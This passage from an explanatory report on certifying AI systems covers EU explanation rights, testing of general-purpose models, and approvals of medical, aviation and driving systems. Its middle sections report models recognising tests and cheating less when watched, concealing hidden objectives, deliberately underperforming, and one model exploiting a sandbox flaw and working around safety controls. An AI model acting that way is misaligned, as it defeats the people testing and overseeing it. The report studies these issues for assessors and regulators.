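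An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helps people notice the AI's mistakes. For example, a radiologist who sees that a heat map highlights the patient's shoulder could ignore the flag. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this idea in a randomised study. Clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure with the help of AI predictions, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. For some of the cases, the clinicians also saw heat maps. The biased predictions made their diagnoses less accurate, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

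Clinicians may be less careful in an online survey than they would be on a ward, and training in how to read the heat maps might have helped them. Even so, a provider should not claim that heat maps make human oversight effective unless it has tested this with the people who will use them. It could run the same kind of study on its own product, include some deliberately wrong flags, and count how many of those radiologists catch with and without the maps.

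The evidence favours making tested performance the condition for approving the X-ray classifier, with separate results for the groups on which it might fail. Explanations would help in deciding which groups to test, but a convincing heat map should not make up for a missing test. Where a readable model performs as well, the assessor should ask the provider why it didn't use one.

### The legal duty to explain a decision

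This reasoning does not apply to the bank's customer. Even if the bank's system is right about 99% of applicants, she may be in the other 1%, and she can't show that without knowing the reasons for its decision. European law gives her a right to an explanation however accurate the system is.

The leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. An operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and otherwise relied on trade secrecy. The information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, even though the assessment had led to the refusal. An Austrian court ordered the company to explain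 the assessment, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the order. A second court then asked the Court of Justice what a proper explanation would contain.

They based their answer on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. In the ISO/IEC draft's terms, the company must give a rationale, and a plausible justification is not enough.

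The customer must also be able to understand the explanation. The Austrian court's appointed expert had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also held that the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. A bank therefore cannot refuse an explanation on the grounds that its neural network has ten million weights.

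The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the bank's pass mark is 50 and the customer scored 48. The bank reruns its model, changing one detail at a time, and finds that she would have scored 53 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She can now check whether the bank has the right date, or argue that people who move house shouldn't be at a disadvantage. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same method, and a Shapley value could not reliably replace it. But several changes might have produced a different result, and the bank could choose to report the least embarrassing one. A regulator who doubts the explanation can ask for all of them.

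A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever granting it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that EU law does not allow such a rule.

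The right under the GDPR concerns decisions that a computer makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person, such as a loan officer, bases on a system's output. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants these explanations to be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. The EU's judges gave the same purpose for the right under the GDPR.

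The bank, as the deployer, has this duty even if only the company that built the system can find out why it gave a low score. Before buying a system, a bank should therefore make sure that it can rerun applications with changed details.

Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The X-ray classifier is high-risk because it is a medical device, so a patient whose collapsed lung it missed would have no right to an explanation under this article unless a court counted the classifier as one of the emergency triage systems listed in Annex III. The right also does not apply where EU or national law restricts it or where other EU law already provides it.

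It is also unclear when the right begins. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets 2 August 2026 as the general date for the AI Act and makes no exception for the chapter that contains Article 86. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk start later, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. Customers can still rely on the GDPR if the bank's software refuses them without human involvement, but they may have to wait if a loan officer refuses them on the software's advice.

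## Certifying general-purpose models

The X-ray classifier does one task, so its provider can specify which films it accepts and count the collapsed lungs it misses. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks that its developer did not list in advance. The same hospital could use one to summarise X-ray reports, answer patients' letters and, as an agent operating other software, book scans.

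The developer cannot specify a domain of use for a general-purpose model because customers keep finding new uses. Without a domain there is nothing to draw a random sample from, so the sample-size formula cannot give a failure rate for the model as a whole. Open-ended outputs are also harder to score than the classifier's flag, which is either right or wrong. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the finding that matters, so somebody has to read it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that calling a model safer than its predecessor means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built".

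An assessor can still use much of the earlier method by certifying a model for a single use. To certify the hospital's model only for summarising chest X-ray reports, radiologists can check 299 randomly chosen summaries. If they find no serious errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of summaries contain one. But this result doesn't cover the letters or the bookings, or developers' claims about the model itself, such as that it does not deceive its users.

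### Small changes in wording

Even for the summaries, the result holds only for the instruction the testers used. A nurse who words the request differently may get a worse summary. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews measurements of this effect. Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing could change which model performed best. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites work in which an extra space or a polite phrase changed a model's predictions.

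Most of these figures come from models that are now old, and the scoring method explains part of the effect. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from rigid marking. For example, if the answer key contains "pneumothorax" and the model writes "collapsed lung", a program that compares words marks the correct answer wrong. A prompt that elicits the technical term then seems to make the model more accurate.

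Modern models are probably less sensitive to wording than the older figures suggest, but the hospital still needs to know how sensitive its own model is. The assessor can treat wording as part of the domain of use by collecting instructions that staff type and pairing each test report with one of them at random.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated this assumption until 2015 because their software recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

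Language models can often recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 conversations and agent tasks from tests from 333 from real use. The models' area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested, the newest in each family did best, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

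These scores depend partly on which model wrote the conversations, a factor that explained about 11% of the variation in the judgements. Conversations written by Claude models generally looked more like real use, whichever model was judging. The experiment also measured what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they do unprompted.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often. Its written reasoning cannot show which, because such reasoning often omits what influenced an answer. Researchers therefore also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Evaluation Awareness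 in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an area under the curve above 0.7.

Whether a model recognises a test matters to an assessor only if recognition changes its behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models on their best behaviour would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the information was correct.

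In an informal experiment, one of the newest models behaved much better when told it was being tested, which is the more worrying direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a task that tempts models to cheat, adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The added line hinted at what the test measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. However, the experiment covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Apollo Research's experiments, where removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

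An assessor therefore can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that internal evidence linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the choices better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

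One remedy is to build the test from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes removing identifying details from past conversations and using them to simulate the new model's deployment. This should make the test harder for the model to recognise and closer to what users ask. It works less well for uses that the new model's abilities will create, since no past conversation contains them.

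### What a clean record can show

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testing a model's behaviour is enough to measure its bias, check its robustness to specified disturbances or show that it has an ability. For example, a test in which a model writes a working computer virus shows that it is able to write one. But they consider such tests insufficient to show that a model does not deceive people or that it has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without revealing it.

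Their reasoning starts from two imaginary models, only one of which has a hidden objective, which it conceals whenever it is under test. Both pass every test, so their records are identical, and an assessor who has only the records cannot tell the models apart. A larger test of the same kind doesn't help, because it adds the same results to both records. The X-ray classifier, by contrast, misses films because they are difficult, so testing it on more films will reveal more misses.

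The argument is sound for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but a real model might not. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose also that 30% of models with one would conceal it perfectly, and that the tests would expose 80% of the rest. A model with a hidden objective would then have a clean record 44% of the time, while a model without one always would. A clean record is therefore useful evidence, because it lowers the assessor's estimate from 10% to about 4.7%.

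Unlimited testing of the same kind would lower the probability of a hidden objective only to 3.2%, because models that conceal theirs perfectly would still pass. If 90% of models with hidden objectives could do this, the limit would be 9.1%, and testing would be almost worthless. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the value of a clean record depends on how well models can recognise tests and control what they reveal, and both abilities seem to be improving.

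The division between kinds of claim is also less clear than Seth and Sankarapu suggest. A model that recognised a bias test could give fairer answers during the test than it gives to real job applicants, so the test might not support even a simple claim about bias. A test can also miss an ability if the model deliberately underperforms or the testers ask in the wrong way.

### Evidence from inside the model

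Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers let outside evaluators examine a model's internals, at first through voluntary pilots. The developer would provide a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a particular property from the model's internal activity. The developer would also identify the parts of the model responsible for a behaviour by changing their activity and observing the effect, and compare the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, such as 0.95 for the probe's area under the curve. Evaluators would repeat the analysis in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights secret, and publish the results, including failures.

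They cite encouraging results from 2025. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams with interpretability tools and access to the training data did better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team with neither, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the tools.

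Even with its impressive figures, the probe would give an assessor many false alarms. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, it would catch at least 95 but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. Because a probe is learned, it can also rely on a shortcut, as the X-ray classifier did with chest drains. Researchers need examples of deception to train a probe, and the deception that matters most may be a kind they have never seen.

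Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into separate meaningful features, have done worse. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies of them, including Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), which found that the autoencoders performed worse than simple probes, and Korznikov and colleagues (2026), which found that they failed to beat random baselines. Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal evidence could become as fragile as the tests it supplements, and that a developer might train a model to satisfy a probe. They hope that agreement among three methods would make this harder.

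Their pilot also avoids the hardest claim because it is limited to properties that an evaluator can check on held-out examples, such as whether a model refuses to help make a biological weapon. The claim that a model has no hidden objective would probably not qualify. They consider the simpler analyses feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but do not consider the full set feasible on models with more than 405 billion.

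Both work for Lexsi Labs, which describes its research as focused on interpretability and explainability. siliconindia's *Aurionpro's Arya.ai Unveils AryaXAI to Enhance AI Transparency and Safety* also named Sankarapu as chief executive of Arya.ai, which offers a product for explaining and monitoring AI models. They could therefore benefit if regulators demanded evidence from model internals. This is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it doesn't affect the argument about identical records, which anyone can check.

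### What testing showed before a disclosure

Anthropic already uses both kinds of evidence. In July 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated an assessment that the earlier Claude Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". By September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

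The September card also disclosed that an outside testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Its own automated audit, of about 4,100 investigations, had already included tasks that were impossible without leaving the sandbox, and the model sometimes tried to get out but failed. Testing before release had therefore revealed the behaviour, but whether an escape attempt succeeded depended on the sandbox as well as the model.

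Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found other rare problems, such as working around safety controls to finish a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a random sample of 4,100 outputs would contain no examples about two-thirds of the time, so auditors have to seek out situations that provoke such behaviour.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates internal activity into words. In some transcripts, the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested on whether it would refuse a request, and complied anyway. In others, it appeared to recognise the test but behaved well without mentioning it. The analysis mostly covered transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, and all the internal activity came from an early version of the model. The analysis can therefore show that these patterns exist, but not how common they are in the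 released version. Anthropic acknowledges that "a sufficiently clever model" might fool its assessment.

### What regulators require instead

European law does not require anyone to certify that a general-purpose model is safe. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, published in July 2025, which it presents as a practical compliance tool comparable to such standards. But following the code does not give a developer the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

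California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies on disclosure. According to Seth and Sankarapu, it requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to produce a transparency report on how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The law does not require an outside audit before release. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside safety checks.

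Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including these. For each, they compared the model access that its accepted evidence seems to require with the access that independent evaluators usually have. They found none whose claims outsiders could fully check. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because it mostly limits itself to properties that tests can measure. They rated 16 as partly checkable and three, including SB 53, as dependent on access that evaluators do not have.

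The ratings involve a lot of judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original texts. They also infer some of the demands. For example, they say that SB 53 requires reports, then conclude that a meaningful report would have to establish the absence of hidden objectives. A regulator could reply that the law only makes developers disclose what they did so that others can judge it. This is a reasonable aim as long as nobody treats the report as proof that the model is safe.

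Independent audits could at least test whether such reports are accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party audits of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, with graded "AI Assurance Levels". Grades would be useful because "independently audited" could mean that an auditor only read the company's documents, or that they reran its tests, inspected its training records and examined the model's internals. The paper also calls for secure access to non-public information and for assurance that continues as risks change.

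An auditor with good access could find out whether the company left failed tests out of its report, whether it tested the version it released, and whether its incident logs match its public account. An outsider cannot check any of this by questioning the model. These checks would not prove that the model has no hidden objective. The auditor's independence also matters, and *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor, along with alternatives.

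## What regulators have approved without a guarantee

Regulators have let companies sell more than a thousand medical devices that use machine learning, and a few automated cars, without proof that any of them always behaves correctly. Aviation regulators have been more cautious and are still writing their rules.

### Aviation: rules before products

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 is a draft for public comment. EASA presents it as a response to the part of the AI Act on requirements for high-risk systems, which includes Articles 9 to 15.

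Reviewers of ordinary aircraft software rely on a trace from each requirement to the code. Nobody can construct such a trace for a neural network, so EASA substitutes learning assurance, a set of checks on how the developer built and tested the model. For a network that finds other aircraft in camera images, the developer first describes the conditions in which it must work, such as daylight and clear air, and the performance it needs. The developer then collects images that represent those conditions, checks their labels and keeps the test images separate from the training images. After training, the developer measures the network's accuracy and robustness, records exactly which version passed and links the results to the aircraft's safety assessment. An auditor can check each step, but the test evidence and the record of careful work don't prove that the network will always behave correctly.

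The proposal also covers explainability and human factors. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for explanations that suit the situation. A pilot with seconds to react needs to know where the other aircraft is and whether the camera is working, while an investigator would want the recorded images and the network's scores. EASA also warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough unless the pilot has training, alerts, a way to override the system and a realistic chance of recovering from its mistakes.

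The amount of evidence required depends on how bad a failure would be, as with other aircraft software, and on how much authority the system has. The table gives EASA's levels of authority, with the sublevels described in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Assists a person, for example by sorting information |
| 1B | Helps a person make a decision |
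| 2A | Cooperates with a person, acting under their oversight |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person on a shared task, under their oversight |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but people can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and people cannot override it |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers Level 1 and 2 systems, which assist people or cooperate with them. Level 3 appears only in draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June, which considers operations where the human user is remote or absent.

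EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical a learned system's function can be, and that safety-related systems are not allowed to keep learning in service. A developer can retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change. The ban on learning in service ensures that the version flying is the one that was tested, which is one of the conditions for using test results to estimate a failure rate.

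The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control or maintenance. Read literally, this would exclude almost every neural network, because nobody can follow a decision through millions of weights. The association also worries that a system at the limits of its domain may stop answering or invent an answer without warning the crew. Developers can test for that by feeding the system unsuitable inputs and counting how often it warns the user.

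Under the sensible approach in EASA's paper, an AI tool used on the ground may need no separate qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but it does need one if people rely on the output for safety without checking it.

None of this is binding yet. Ryan reports that comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its replies as of September. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final decision for 2027. The proposal is generic, so EASA needs a second one to connect it to the existing rules for particular aviation domains. The plan scheduled that second proposal for the first quarter of 2026, but EASA had not published it as of September.

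### A standard with a ceiling

Developers will find more of the technical detail in a joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE and SAE International, two organisations that write aviation standards, set up the committee responsible for it in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that would keep the existing rules for ordinary software and add a process for the learned part.

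The draft treats a model and the data processing it needs as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". For the aircraft detector, the unit would include the program that resizes camera images before they reach the network.

The first edition will cover only systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will go no higher than software Level C, which is for failures that could greatly increase the crew's workload or injure people but should not destroy the aircraft. If the hazard assessment puts a function at Level A or B, the developer cannot use the standard. The first edition also excludes human factors and information security, on which the committee is preparing separate reports.

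According to the committee's slides, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so "correct" has to mean that the model stays within an agreed error rate. A detector that misses two aircraft in 100 would be correct if the limit were three, whereas under DO-178C a function that fails to meet its requirement in two cases out of 100 has a bug.

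SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and the report on use cases are expected by the end of June 2027, so the first developers to use the standard may not have worked examples.

### The first candidate for the cockpit

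The best-known candidate for approval is PilotEye, which uses a neural network from the Swiss company Daedalean to find nearby aircraft in camera images. It is meant to help pilots who fly light aircraft alone. Aerospace Testing International reports that PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane, at two miles and a drone of up to 20 pounds at a few hundred yards.

Two light aircraft heading straight at each other, each flying at 120 knots, would close a two-mile gap in about 26 seconds, which gives a pilot time to look and turn. At the same speed, a pilot would reach a hovering drone 300 yards away in just over four seconds. If PilotEye misses something, a pilot who still looks out of the window may be no worse off than without it.

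PilotEye's certification has taken longer than expected. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the company expected approval by early 2025. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, quoted EASA's AI programme manager on a framework that would allow a first approval in 2025. But in June 2025, Daedalean was still working with EASA and the FAA, the American aviation regulator, to certify PilotEye and a helicopter version at Level C (AIN, 2025). Destinus's planned acquisition of Daedalean was announced that August. AOPA reports that Destinus plans to use the technology in unmanned aircraft.

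There seems to be no public record that either authority has certified PilotEye since then, or that any regulator has approved a learned component for an airborne function whose failure could destroy an aircraft. A speaker from the PilotEye project told Aerospace Testing International that neural networks had analysed engine data but had never performed a critical function in real time. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* also says that AI already supports airlines but faces obstacles in safety-critical roles. Aviation therefore has a detailed account of the evidence a regulator might want, but no operating record to show whether that evidence is enough.

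### Medicine: more than a thousand clearances

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised far more AI systems. Its public list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025 and was growing by more than 200 a year. Most of the devices analyse medical images.

Nearly all of them reached the market through a procedure called 510(k). The company names a similar device already on sale and shows that the new one has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. The maker of CXRDetectAI, for example, compared its product with older software for chest X-rays. The FDA has a separate route, called De Novo, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

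The 510(k) procedure saves companies from repeating research that others have done by comparing a new device with an older one, but its value depends on the older device. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices they studied could be traced back through these comparisons to a device that did not use AI. A comparison with such a device can establish that both products measure the same thing, but the older device's record provides little evidence of how a neural network will behave on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

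The FDA does not always require AI medical devices to be tested on patients before it authorises them. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 devices had been through a randomised trial, which can show whether patients do better when doctors use the device. Software that only sharpens an image may not need a trial. Some of the 226 may have had unpublished tests, but a hospital deciding whether to buy one of these devices cannot evaluate those tests.

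*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined recalls among the 950 AI devices the FDA had cleared by November 2024. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and devices without reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls.

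This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that better testing before sale would have caught some of the faults, because companies that skip clinical tests may differ in other ways. Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of safety. In the US, a recall can be a software correction as well as a withdrawal, and the fault may lie outside the learned part of the product. A company that monitors its product closely will find more reasons to recall it, and a bad product may have no recalls because nobody monitors it.

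The 6% is a share of devices, not of uses, so nobody can convert it into a risk for patients. The 60 devices could have analysed ten thousand scans or ten million. Many of the 950 had also been on sale for only a year or two, so later faults are missing from the count.

### Utah's staged pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) describes the conditions in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

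By the sample-size rule, if physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. If they find none in 500, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That limit might be good enough for a mild cream but would not be for a drug that could cause birth defects, so the short list of treatments is as important as the reviews.

These figures hold only if the physicians notice every error. If they catch only half, 500 clean reviews would support a limit of only about 1.2%. A physician reading the file can see that a treatment doesn't suit the patient's answers, but may not discover that the patient left out an allergy. The reviews could also miss rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 had a severe reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500.

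The limits also apply only to the version the physicians reviewed. If Nolla Health changed the model after patient 300, only the last 200 clean cases would count for the new version, and they would support a limit of about 1.5%.

Until patient 100, a physician can stop a bad prescription. After that, a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician sees the case. The weekly samples could take a while to reveal a problem. If physicians check 20 cases a week and the system starts getting 1% of prescriptions wrong, they have an 82% chance of seeing no errors in any given week and would need five weeks on average to find one.

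The pilot is only two months old, so it is too early to judge its results. But its design is better than putting the system straight on sale, because a physician should see the first errors before they affect patients.

### Road vehicles: auditing the maker's case

A 1958 international agreement lets one country's authority approve a type of vehicle under United Nations rules, and other countries that apply those rules accept the approval. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, was the first such rule for cars that drive themselves while the driver does something else. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The speed limit for these systems was originally 60 km/h, and an amendment raised it to 130 km/h.

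The regulation requires the car to avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It gives this phrase a precise meaning for some situations, such as when a slower car cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a crash if the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds before braking takes effect, followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the difference is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 metres. The movement of the other car must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

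A tester can check this requirement on a track with a dummy car, and Article 15 of the AI Act has no comparable pass mark. But the requirement does not specify how often the network that interprets the sensors may fail to detect the other car. To assess that, the authority relies partly on an audit. The manufacturer must document how the system works, which hazards it identified, how it dealt with them and how it tested the result. It must also show that it manages safety throughout the system's life. The authority or its technical service examines this file and runs its own tests on a track and on public roads.

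The approach lets assessors look for hazards that no standard test covers, but they may have to rely heavily on what the manufacturer shows them. A manufacturer that overlooked a hazard will probably have left it out of the file too.

Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, granted the first approval under the regulation in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot at up to 60 km/h. In December 2024 it approved a version for up to 95 km/h, which works only on German motorways, in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle. The driver may watch a film but must be ready to take over. Under the regulation, the car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before it starts to bring itself to a stop.

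Drive Pilot has no published crash rate comparable with Waymo's, and it has probably driven too few miles to produce a meaningful one. Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving the system out of its revised S-Class for the time being. If so, few new cars will add to those miles.

China granted its first approvals for this level of automation in December 2025. One Changan model may drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on specified expressways in Chongqing, and one Arcfox model at up to 80 km/h on specified roads in Beijing. Selected companies operate the cars, so private buyers cannot switch the system on themselves.

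In January 2026 a UN working group also agreed on a broader draft global regulation, which covers automated driving systems in general, including cars with no driver to take over. It would require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), tests, and monitoring after sale. The full forum planned to vote in June. A new UN regulation normally takes more than six months to come into force, so even if the vote took place on schedule, vehicles approved under the regulation would have no time to build up a record by December 2026.

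The European Union's 2022 rule for fully automated vehicles suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). Showing that a vehicle meets this limit by testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or five and a half years for a fleet of 1,500 robotaxis working ten hours a day. An authority that approves the vehicle sooner has to rely mostly on the manufacturer's safety case.

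### What the approvals have in common

| System | Main evidence | Main limits | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PilotEye | Learning assurance, flight tests | Advises the pilot; Level C | No known certificate |
| AI devices cleared by the FDA | Comparison with an older device | A stated medical use | 60 of the first 950 recalled |
| Utah's acne pilot | Physicians' reviews of real cases | Acne only; a short list of treatments | Too early to judge |
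| Drive Pilot | Audit of the maker's file, track and road tests | German motorways, up to 95 km/h | No published crash rate |

All four systems have a narrow domain of use, which makes testing more informative because the testers know which conditions to cover. A narrow domain protects people only if something enforces its limits. Drive Pilot can prevent activation when the car is not on a motorway, whereas a medical device often depends on staff reading the instructions.

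Human fallback is also common, but it depends on the person knowing when to step in. Drive Pilot prompts the driver to take over when it detects that it has reached its limits. But if it fails to detect an obstacle, it doesn't warn the driver, just as the X-ray classifier doesn't warn the radiologist when it misses a collapsed lung.

Only some regulators release systems in stages. Utah relaxes its supervision as cases accumulate, and the KBA approved automated driving at 95 km/h three years after approving it at 60 km/h. An FDA clearance, however, usually lets a company sell a device nationwide from the first day. The FDA's recall record supports staged release, since a limited first release would have exposed fewer patients to the faults found within a year.

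Process audits are central to EASA's proposal and to the UN rules. A 510(k) clearance focuses on the product, although the FDA has separate quality rules for manufacturers and inspects some of them. The available results cannot show which approach is safer, because aviation has no approved product and the automated cars have no published crash rate. Regulators also started with systems whose mistakes looked tolerable, so if few of these systems cause serious harm, that may be because of which systems were chosen rather than the quality of the evidence.

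The best data on outcomes comes from the United States, which does not require approval for automated cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, although states such as California require permits to operate driverless cars. NHTSA orders companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. They cannot do this for Drive Pilot, or for a cleared medical device whose maker doesn't publish how often hospitals use it.

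Utah could produce a similar record with little extra work, because its physicians already have to review each of the first 500 cases. The state would only have to publish the number of prescriptions, the number of errors and which software version made each error.

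## Deciding whether to certify, restrict or refuse

By now, an assessor of the X-ray classifier might have test results on 750 collapsed lungs, a record of searches for edge cases, a proof about tiny pixel changes and a set of heat maps. The assessor can't add these up into a single score, because each is evidence about something different. Engineers combine such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

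### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

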